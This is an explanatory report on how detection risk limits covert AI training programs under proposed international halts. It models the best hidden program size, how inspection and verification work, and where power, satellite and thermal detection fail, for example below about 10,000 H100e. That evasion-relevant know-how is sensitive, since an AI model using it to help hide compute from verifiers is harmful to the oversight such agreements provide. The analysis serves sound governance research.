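# Detection risk as a limit on the size of covert AI training programs

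## What a covert training program is and why its size matters

A covert training program is an effort to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system in breach of a halt, hidden from those who enforce the halt. A halt here means a binding agreement or law that stops or caps the training of AI systems beyond a stated level. Researchers have drafted such agreements in some detail, mostly because they fear that AI far more capable than people would escape human control. Every draft faces the problem that whoever keeps training while the others stop can gain a lead. The size of that lead depends largely on how big the secret program can grow before somebody notices it.

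No such halt is in force. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the two countries agreed at a summit in September 2026 on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses a slowdown that was still a proposal that month and rested on commitments by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. Because no such halt has yet existed, the evidence about cheating on one is indirect. It comes from models, tracking of today's data centers and chips, and the history of other secret programs.

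### Why frontier training is large

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. In training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, and software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers estimate that this takes about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per weight for each token. The total over a training run is called its training compute. A model with 100 billion weights that learns from 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹², or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

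Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40 percent of that peak. One H100 would perform about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and the run above would need some 29,000 chip-days. That is a month of work for a thousand H100s or five years for sixteen.

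Developers own many kinds of chips, and analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e). Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) defines the unit by processing performance, which he considers the measure most relevant to training. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The research group Epoch AI uses the same unit in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Frontier runs are far larger than 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimated that a national project in the United States could carry out a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest run yet carried out, which had therefore used around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the rate assumed above, a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy roughly 115,000 H100s for 100 days. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that with servers, networking and cooling included, so the whole cluster would draw some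 160 megawatts, as much as 130,000 American homes use. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so developers normally put them in one building or campus, although some engineers hope to train across many separate sites.

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade, a roughly millionfold increase. The same brief gives two reasons for building verification around compute. Frontier AI requires it, and large clusters are physical and easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Both reasons apply best to the largest training runs and less to a developer who settles for a smaller one.

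### Two regimes a cheat would have to evade

The stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt frontier development until researchers know how to proceed safely, potentially for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Some models already in use took more compute to train than the ban would allow, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), but existing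 models could stay in service.

An inspector cannot count FLOP from outside a building, so the draft controls the chips as well. Nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100e, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. This works as a registration threshold, the cluster size above which an owner must declare its chips. By the arithmetic above, sixteen H100s would need five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but only about 18 days for one of 10²². The owner of a small legal cluster could therefore quietly exceed the level that requires approval but would struggle to reach the level that is banned outright.

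Governments would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers to find existing chips. They would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to declared chips, to check that owners are running existing models on them and not training new ones. The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Penalties start with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting a project.

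*Article VII* of the treaty text accompanying *If Anyone Builds It* presents letting countries keep their chips and use them under supervision as an incentive to join. It compares this arrangement with nuclear safeguards, under which a country may keep nuclear material if inspectors can confirm peaceful use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that a country that decided to break the agreement would already have its hardware, and others would have little time to respond.

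Plan A, the other proposal, lets development continue at a controlled pace. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026 as a year-by-year scenario, *AI 2040*, which they call a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029 and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo.

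Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, summarizes the rules. The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They also locate existing chips and move nearly all of them into "whitesites", licensed data centers that each side may audit. The planners expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, so a covert program would have to use the remaining 1.5 percent. A capability ceiling then applies to everyone. Both countries raise it together until AI systems reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, when they pause again. Each country regulates its own companies while the others check.

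Plan A also requires developers to publish their AI research. Openness helps outsiders spot dangerous work, but covert projects can use the publications too. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release, people worry that the result would help covert projects, and the two presidents negotiate a ban. An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that such bargaining is the plan's only procedure for deciding what to prohibit. The planners replied that handling disputes case by case would still improve on the status quo. But unsettled rules make it harder to judge whether a country is cheating, since the same experiment might be legal one year and a violation the next.

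The proposals differ most in how they affect the legal frontier, the most capable AI that the rules allow at a given time. MIRI's draft keeps it nearly constant, so even a hidden program that improves slowly will eventually pass it. Under Plan A the legal frontier rises for years, so a hidden program has to keep up with it using a small fraction of the chips.

Neither set of rules could take full effect tomorrow. David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to a pause now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and use inspectors and satellites to confirm that the sites stayed idle. That would be costly, but it would make concealment harder in one respect, because any large data center still running would look suspicious.

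### Who might cheat

A developer can break a halt by running forbidden training on declared chips and disguising it as permitted work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to records, staff and hardware would make this extremely difficult. If so, a developer serious about cheating needs chips that the inspectors do not know about. Four kinds of developer might try to gather such chips, and they differ a good deal in money, territory and what they have to fear.

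A great power has more resources for a covert program than any other actor. Epoch AI's estimate for a national project assumes spending at a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program, and a government with such a budget also controls military land, secrecy laws and an intelligence service. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter expected that the American and Chinese governments could build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any outsider. No court can punish such a state, but its rival might respond by resuming the race or, under Plan A's arrangement for mutual destruction of compute, destroying its data centers. For a great power, the need to hide a secret program will usually limit it well before money does.

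Smaller states also have territory and police, but they generally have to import the chips, which are made in the United States, China or countries close to one of the two. Some of these states might never sign a halt agreement. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt on anyone else, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A smaller state would therefore have reason to try, and to do so secretly, because stronger countries could cut off its supplies, impose sanctions or disrupt the project.

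A large AI company already has experienced staff, working code and installed chips, which most governments lack. But it has no territory, so every site it uses is under a government that can search the premises and prosecute the managers. Discovery would also put its lawful business at risk. The danger to the company therefore depends heavily on whether its home government wants to find out. A company that cheats with its government's protection is, for purposes of detection, part of a state program.

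A small private group might have perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars and a rented room. Its members could face prison and have no diplomats to bargain for them, but they leave very little to find. Under MIRI's draft, they could own 16 H100e without telling anyone. That much compute is currently almost useless for frontier training. Such groups matter mainly because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling.

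### The argument as a chain

Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo is confident that this number would stay low enough that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects. His reasoning has five steps.

1. *A larger program leaves more signatures.* A signature is an observable trace, such as power draw, heat, building work, chip orders or hiring. The parts on power, on chip purchases and on staff examine these traces one by one, and the part on distributed training asks whether a developer could grow without them by scattering its chips.
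2. *More signatures raise the chance of discovery.* This holds only if someone is looking and can tell an illegal site from a lawful one, since both give off the same heat. The same parts compare what observers can see with what they can recognize.
3. *Fear of discovery limits size.* A developer weighs what extra chips would gain it against what exposure would cost. The next part sets out this trade-off as a model.
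4. *Limited size limits compute.* Training compute is chips multiplied by speed and time, so a small program can make up some ground by running longer, at the price of more months in which someone may find it. The part on hidden compute puts figures on the total.
5. *Limited compute limits capability.* Better algorithms, whether homegrown, stolen or simply published, loosen this connection. One later part estimates how far a hidden program would trail the legal frontier, and another follows what happens as chips and algorithms improve.

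The steps depend on one another, and a failure at any of them would let a hidden program grow more capable than the other steps suggest. Fear of discovery is probably the step that varies most between developers. A government that expects only a diplomatic protest will risk a much larger program than a company director who expects prison, even if both are equally likely to be caught. A state that has decided to break the agreement openly has no reason to keep its program small. To stop such a state, MIRI's draft relies on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, direct disruption of the project.

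## How the risk of being caught sets a maximum size

A developer planning a covert program must decide how many chips to use and for how long. Economists compare the gains and costs of such choices. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), for example, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. For a covert program, the risk of punishment is part of that cost.

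### The chance of staying hidden

The detection hazard, h(S), is the chance per year that observers find a program of S H100e that is still hidden. To stay hidden for T years, the program must escape notice in every short interval of that period. Its probability of escaping in each interval is just under one, and multiplying these probabilities gives exp(−h(S)·T), the chance that it stays hidden throughout. A hazard of 60 percent a year therefore means a 45 percent chance of discovery within the first year. The chance is lower than 60 percent because the hazard applies only while the program is still hidden.

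Suppose that success is worth V to the developer, and that discovery ends the program and brings a penalty of C. If p is the chance of staying hidden, the expected payoff is p·V − (1 − p)·C. The table applies this formula to three programs that each need five years, using invented hazards, values and penalties.

| Program | Hazard per year | Chance of staying hidden for five years | Value of success | Payoff if penalty is 0 | Payoff if penalty is 20 | Payoff if penalty is 50 |
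|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 78% | 10 | 7.8 | 3.4 | −3.3 |
| Medium | 20% | 37% | 40 | 14.7 | 2.1 | −16.9 |
| Large | 60% | 5% | 100 | 5.0 | −14.0 | −42.5 |

With no penalty, the medium program does best. The large one would be worth more than twice as much if it finished, but it would probably lose all its work before then. A penalty of 20 makes the small program the best choice, and a penalty of 50 makes all three worse than not cheating. The same observers with the same equipment can therefore limit different developers to different program sizes, depending on how much each would lose if caught. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is.

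### When there is a best size

The trade-off is easier to see if each chip adds *a* to the yearly hazard and each chip-year (one chip running for one year) adds *b* to the value of success. The risk then depends only on the total number of chip-years, X, and the expected payoff is exp(−aX)·(bX + C) − C, where C is the penalty for being caught. One more chip-year adds *b* if the program stays hidden, but it also adds *a* to the risk of losing bX + C, the value gained so far plus the penalty. The developer does best to stop at X = 1/a − C/b, where the gain *b* equals the added expected loss, a(bX + C).

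If each 10,000 chips add two percentage points to the yearly hazard of discovery, a developer with no penalty to fear would aim for 500,000 chip-years, such as 100,000 chips for five years, and accept a 63 percent chance of discovery. A penalty equal in value to 200,000 chip-years reduces the best five-year program to 60,000 chips and the risk to 45 percent. With a penalty equal to 500,000 chip-years, the best program size is zero.

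This balance exists only because each added chip raises the hazard. In very small clusters, an added chip probably raises it very little, since Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100e in the world. The hazard may also level off for very large programs. Once a program is so big that observers will soon notice it anyway, doubling it adds little risk, and a developer willing to risk detection at that size might as well use every chip it can get. Some programs also have value only above a minimum size, for instance because a smaller one would never overtake the legal frontier. Their developers must choose between that minimum and no program.

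The hazard will rarely stay constant either. It may jump while trucks deliver equipment and fall once a site is running. One can account for this by replacing h·T with the sum of the yearly hazards.

Developers also have to guess their own hazard of detection, and uncertainty does not necessarily restrain them. Suppose a developer considers hazards of 5 and 60 percent a year equally likely. Its chance of going undetected for five years is the average of 78 and 5 percent, or about 41 percent. If it knew the hazard was 32.5 percent, midway between the two, the chance would be only 20 percent. If five years pass without detection, the odds that the hazard is the low one rise from even to about 16 to 1, which would encourage the developer to expand.

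Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe similar shifts in secret nuclear weapons programs. Their model subtracts an index of detection capability from an index of the ability to evade it. The starting values, 50 for detection and 20 for evasion, favor the observers, but they offer the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. They expect evasion tools to improve smoothly because commercial demand drives them, while detection has historically improved in jumps after a crisis. If such a jump comes while a state is partway through a secret program, the state may pause, scale back or "sprint", which means it stops hiding the program and races to finish it.

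### How weak signals combine

Observers usually have to combine several inconclusive signs, such as unexplained power use, a gap in chip sales records and a few engineers who have stopped publishing. The standard way to do this is Bayes' rule. It starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that a site is covert before anyone looks at it, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each sign. This ratio is how many times more often the sign appears at covert sites than at lawful ones.

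Suppose that 10 of 10,000 industrial sites are covert, and that each of the three signs appears at half of the covert sites and 5 percent of the lawful ones. The prior odds that a site is covert are 1 to 999, and each sign has a likelihood ratio of 10. A site with one sign therefore has odds of 10 to 999, or about a 1 percent chance of being covert. If the signs are independent, a site with all three has odds of 1,000 to 999, or about even.

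A search for unexplained power use alone would flag five of the ten covert sites and some 500 lawful ones. Covert sites are so rare that even a sign ten times as common among them as among lawful sites produces mostly false alarms. Investigators who wait for all three signs will flag only about one lawful site, but also only about one covert site, so a stricter standard of evidence lowers the detection hazard.

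Assuming that the signs are independent is also generous. Suppose that 100 of the lawful sites are secret military data centers, which use a lot of power, buy chips quietly and forbid their staff to publish. Each sign can still appear at 5 percent of lawful sites, but about 100 lawful sites show all three. The odds are about 1 to 100 after one sign and about 1 to 80 after three. Once analysts know that a data center is secretive, they learn little more from its quiet purchases and lack of publications. An employee's testimony about what the chips are computing would move the odds much further, because a lawful military site would not produce it.

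The amount of evidence observers need depends on the error rates they can tolerate. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) calculates this amount for a proposed method of detecting banned nuclear weapons in orbit with a beam and a neutron counter. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio roughly follows a bell curve with variance 2Λ and a mean of Λ if a weapon is present or −Λ if it is not. The inspector's chosen false-alarm and detection rates determine the required Λ, which equals (z₁ + z₂)²/2, where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the two rates. For 5 percent false alarms and 95 percent detection, Λ must reach about 5.4. Cutting false alarms to one in a thousand raises it to 11.2, so the inspector needs about twice as much data.

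Physicists can estimate how many neutrons to expect from a warhead, but nobody has comparable figures for what a covert AI program would look like, and analysts would have to supply many of them by judgment. More familiar kinds of arms control have the same problem. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) describes a probability model for judging whether the host of a weapons inspection is cheating. Its inputs include the inspecting country's prior beliefs about how the host might cheat, and the modelers chose some of the other probabilities somewhat arbitrarily. Two governments could enter the same observations into such a model and get different answers.

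### Suspicion, evidence and public proof

Getting caught can mean that analysts suspect a site and look harder, that a government has evidence strong enough to act on, for example by imposing sanctions, or that it has proof it can publish and that will convince other countries. A program will usually attract suspicion well before anyone can prove what it is, so the hazard of suspicion is higher than the hazard of proof. The relevant hazard depends on how much evidence would trigger the consequence the developer fears. A company director has to worry about a search warrant, for which American police need only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof of guilt, while a great power may worry only about proof that turns its allies against it.

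Inspections are the usual way to turn suspicion into evidence. Scher suggests that even unreliable lie-detector results could help by prompting further investigation, and proposes international search warrants to follow up. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, without right of refusal. No member has ever done so, and such a right raises developers' perceived risk of being caught only if they believe someone will use it.

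Public proof is even harder to provide because publishing intelligence can reveal how a government obtained it. Mistakes can also have serious consequences. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over stocks of banned weapons that inspectors later failed to find.

Governments often bargain in advance over how much proof they will be able to obtain. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have reassured governments but also given them opportunities to spy. Daley regards both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. The talks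 failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 ambiguous tremors occurred each year and inspectors chose among them at random. A country that carried out one secret test a year for five years would face a 27 percent chance of having a test site inspected under a quota of three inspections a year, and a 53 percent chance under a quota of seven. If better seismometers cut the number of ambiguous tremors to ten a year, a quota of three would give an 83 percent chance, so a country that can identify suspicious sites more accurately can accept a smaller quota.

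New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. A small quota could work because the host did not know which missile they would choose. But these inspections covered declared sites, and each country relied on its satellites and other national technical means to look for anything undeclared. An AI halt verified the same way would be better at catching forbidden work on declared chips than at finding a hidden cluster. The number of inspections can therefore be a misleading measure of how well violations would be detected. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that verification tools are not all equally strong.

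Panda and McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI tend to confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries' civilian nuclear programs stay civilian. It aims for timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, so it concentrates on amounts large enough to matter. Arms control verification lets the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying, and its methods vary by treaty. Panda and McKeon add that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. New START inspections, for example, stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, although the inspectors' methods still worked.

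Daley imagines an AI agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint body would compare the records with chip inventories and could request managed access (a visit under agreed restrictions) when evidence pointed to a violation. The two countries would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences, which would shorten the argument between evidence and penalty. Even so, the access needed for reassurance can also expose secrets useful in a war, a problem Daley takes from research on why arms control is rare. A country with nothing illegal to hide may therefore refuse an inspection, which makes a refusal weaker evidence of a violation.

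### When fear of discovery is not enough

The model so far assumes that discovery ends the program, but a powerful state might expect to carry on. Suppose that the large program in the table has an even chance of being completed after discovery. At a penalty of 20, its expected payoff rises from −14 to about 33. The medium program reaches only 15 and the small one 4, so the developer should now build the largest. If discovery never stopped the work and carried no penalty, there would be no size limit. The lack of detail about how to respond to discovery is a serious gap in the existing proposals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect violations but leaves the response to future work, and Scher notes that MIRI's draft does not specify in detail how countries should enforce its research restrictions.

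A program might also need very little time. At a hazard of 60 percent a year, a developer has a 74 percent chance of staying hidden for six months. But a shorter run needs more chips to do the same amount of training. If the hazard grows in proportion to size, using ten times the chips for a tenth of the time carries the same total risk. A short, large program is less likely to be detected only if the hazard grows more slowly than size. The risk also begins before training, when the developer starts to order chips or prepare a site.

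Slow responses help short programs more than long ones. If rivals need nine months to act on a discovery, they can stop a one-year program only if they detect it in the first three months. At a hazard of 60 percent, this raises the program's chance of finishing from 55 to 86 percent. Wasil and colleagues want detection to be early as well as reliable, so that it comes before a cheat has gained a meaningful advantage. They recommend combining several imperfect methods so that each covers weaknesses in the others, which works best if the methods do not all fail for the same reason.

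Rivals may also misread each other. The debate about this centers on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise doubts that a great power would recognize the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage might fail to stop progress. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's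 project as an imminent threat to their survival, and suggests managing the danger with stabilizing measures.

A halt eases part of this problem because observers would have to find undeclared chips above a stated number, which is a more definite task than judging how close a rival is to superintelligence. False accusations would still weaken deterrence. If a country faces punishment of severity *C* with probability *d* when it cheats and *f* when it complies, the threat gives it an incentive to comply of only (*d* − *f*)·*C*. With *d* at 60 percent and *f* at 30 percent, false accusations cut the deterrent effect in half.

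Defenders of verification can reply that it only has to make cheating a worse choice than complying, which does not require catching every cheat. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from cooperating but neither can rely on the other. Reliable information about the other side can make a deal possible.

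Let V be the value of a successful covert program, C the penalty for being caught, and B what a country gains from complying while the agreement holds. In the model, if discovery ends the program, a country does better by complying once the chance of discovery exceeds (V − B)/(V + C). For the medium program, V is 40, C is 50 and B is 10, so the threshold is one in three. The program's actual chance of discovery over five years is 63 percent, well above that. But if success is worth 1,000, the threshold rises to 94 percent.

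The reply is therefore strong when a government expects only a modest gain from winning, but weak when it believes that winning would end the contest permanently. Panda and McKeon advise against planning for the worst case, but they also observe that governments find worst cases harder to set aside when a technology's possible consequences are graver. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. A leading side that expects a lasting monopoly has little reason to accept monitoring.

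## Power, heat and construction

The chips in a covert program turn almost all of their electricity into heat, which the operator has to release outdoors. Observers can therefore look for the power supply, the cooling equipment, the heat itself or the earlier construction work. Smaller programs produce fainter signs, and below some size these resemble the signs of an ordinary business.

### From chips to megawatts

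According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. That is 1.2 kilowatts per chip, although the chip itself draws at most 0.7. Most of the rest goes to the other processors, memory and fans in the same server. The table scales the figure up and compares it with Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center at the end of November 2026. Epoch AI put that site's IT power, which covers computing equipment but not cooling, at 1,246 megawatts.

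| H100s | Power at 1.2 kW per chip | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 0.5% |
| 50,000 | 60 MW | 5% |
| 500,000 | 600 MW | 48% |

These figures are somewhat low for a whole site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 percent to server power for other computing equipment. It then multiplies the total by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for other operators, to cover cooling and electrical losses at peak load. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts. By this method, 5,000 chips need 7.3 megawatts for computing equipment and a site built to supply 9 to 10 megawatts.

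Power demand also depends on the type of chip. Colossus 2 runs on newer Nvidia chips and uses about 0.84 kilowatts of IT power per H100e. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia uses about 2.1, based on the 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100e reported in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. A hidden cluster of 50,000 H100e would therefore need about 42 megawatts with the Nvidia chips and 105 with the Huawei ones, so a Chinese program that could not obtain foreign chips would be easier to notice. However, performance per watt keeps improving, as a later part discusses.

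### From heat to landscape

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why operators put so much of the equipment outdoors. A current Nvidia rack is about two meters tall, holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, ten times as much as a typical rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to a separate loop of water. The operator cools this water outdoors with chillers, which work like refrigerators, or with chillers and cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water. Some H100 servers still use air cooling. Scher and Thiergart think a state could fairly easily hide the differences between cooling at AI data centers and at others.

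A large site also needs a substation to lower the voltage from the power lines, and usually rows of backup diesel generators. Together these take up far more land than the chips. The main building of Colossus 1, the older site in Memphis, covers 0.07 square kilometers, but Epoch AI measured 0.39 for the whole site. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometers and had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, the size of a supermarket. Land clearing and big construction crews are therefore signs of only the largest programs.

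### Measuring a data center from above

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers. Its researchers learn of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media or commercial databases. They then buy satellite images and look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. Building and air-quality permits often list the generators and name the owner.

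To estimate power, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans and floor area. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity. The researchers then divide that capacity by an overhead factor to get the IT power, because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A calculation from the water flow listed in a permit gives about 212 megawatts.

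Few estimates are that close. A satellite image does not show how hard the cooling units are working, so the true capacity could be half or double the model's estimate. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates ranged from 77 to 118 percent of it. They expect 80 percent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They can also misidentify equipment. When they mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

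The method worked well at Colossus 2, a site that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows from land clearing in February 2025. By June 2026, the site's cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and its gas turbines about 900, and the owner's securities filing implied at least 830. The project started next to an existing building, but 121 new chillers stood at the site by September 2025. Reusing a building can save a developer months of construction, but a project of this size still needs visible cooling equipment.

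Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents after revising which chips the site probably held, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Its estimate of the site's power hardly changed. An observer who measured a hidden site's power correctly could therefore still misjudge its training capacity by almost a factor of two.

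Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The group acknowledges that it often misses sites under about 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would fall below that size.

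The chance of finding a covert site could be higher or much lower than 46 percent. It could be higher because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and has far fewer resources than an intelligence agency. It could be much lower because most owners in the database announced their projects or filed for permits, and a covert developer would avoid publicity.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization, also distinguishes between measuring a known site and finding an unknown one. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from that month showed unfinished foundations. The analyst knew where to look, however, and warns that even a very large data center may look too generic to identify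 without a known location. Smaller ones can occupy existing commercial buildings and show no distinctive features.

### What thermal imaging adds

Ordinary images show what equipment a site has, and sometimes whether it is running. Epoch AI judged one building at Huawei's Inner Mongolia site to be operating partly because some cooling fans left colored streaks in the image as they turned. Thermal cameras detect heat directly, including at night. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data center has started up and what cooling equipment it has.

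There is less evidence from space. SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says its image of a Bitcoin mine in Texas shows which parts were active (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). The image's 3.5-meter resolution is fine enough to separate one building from the next. The Federation of American Scientists expects heat from buildings, chillers and substations to be visible at that resolution but treats this as a subject for future research.

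A study of NASA satellite data also found that the ground around data centers warmed by 0.3 to 9.1°C after they opened, according to an Al Jazeera report carried by Grenada Chronicle. The study covered 6,733 sites outside densely populated areas. Replacing vegetation with roofs and concrete also warms the ground, so the increase is not a measure of waste heat, and a new warehouse might cause some of the same warming.

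Thermal imaging would probably help most in checking that data centers stay cold after governments order them to shut down, because observers would already know where to look. It would help less in finding unknown sites, since steelworks and bakeries also give off heat.

### Where each method stops working

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small a data center has to be before observers can no longer tell it from other buildings. The paper calls this size the breaking point of a detection method. The table gives its estimates for sites that nobody has tried to hide, at roughly one kilowatt per H100e.

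| Size of site | Power | What satellite images show | What electricity records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | A large, steady load, also typical of crypto mines, factories and big hospitals |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hotels, hospitals and supermarkets | A load like that of a cold-storage warehouse or large hotel |
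| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | A load like those of a very large number of businesses |

Satellite images can reveal sites as small as about 10,000 H100e by their cooling equipment. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have cooling towers, but only 3 percent of smaller buildings do, so a row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters stands out. At 1,000 H100e, the operator would normally use chillers like those on many other buildings, and at 100 H100e, nothing outside the building is distinctive.

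The figure of 10,000 is based on a single test of Joshua Clymer's software for identifying data centers in satellite images. The software recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, since software that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten note that more effort, or methods known only to intelligence agencies, might reveal smaller sites.

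The limit for Clymer's software is 10 megawatts, but Epoch AI often misses sites smaller than 100 megawatts. The figures differ mainly because Clymer's software had to recognize a data center in an image, while Epoch AI first has to learn that a site exists. A search for covert programs has to do both. If software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the roughly six million commercial buildings in the United States, analysts would have 60,000 false alarms to check.

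Other detection methods also have weaknesses. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling machinery, even underground, but only if they are placed near a site that observers already suspect. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, so intercepting outside communications reveals little.

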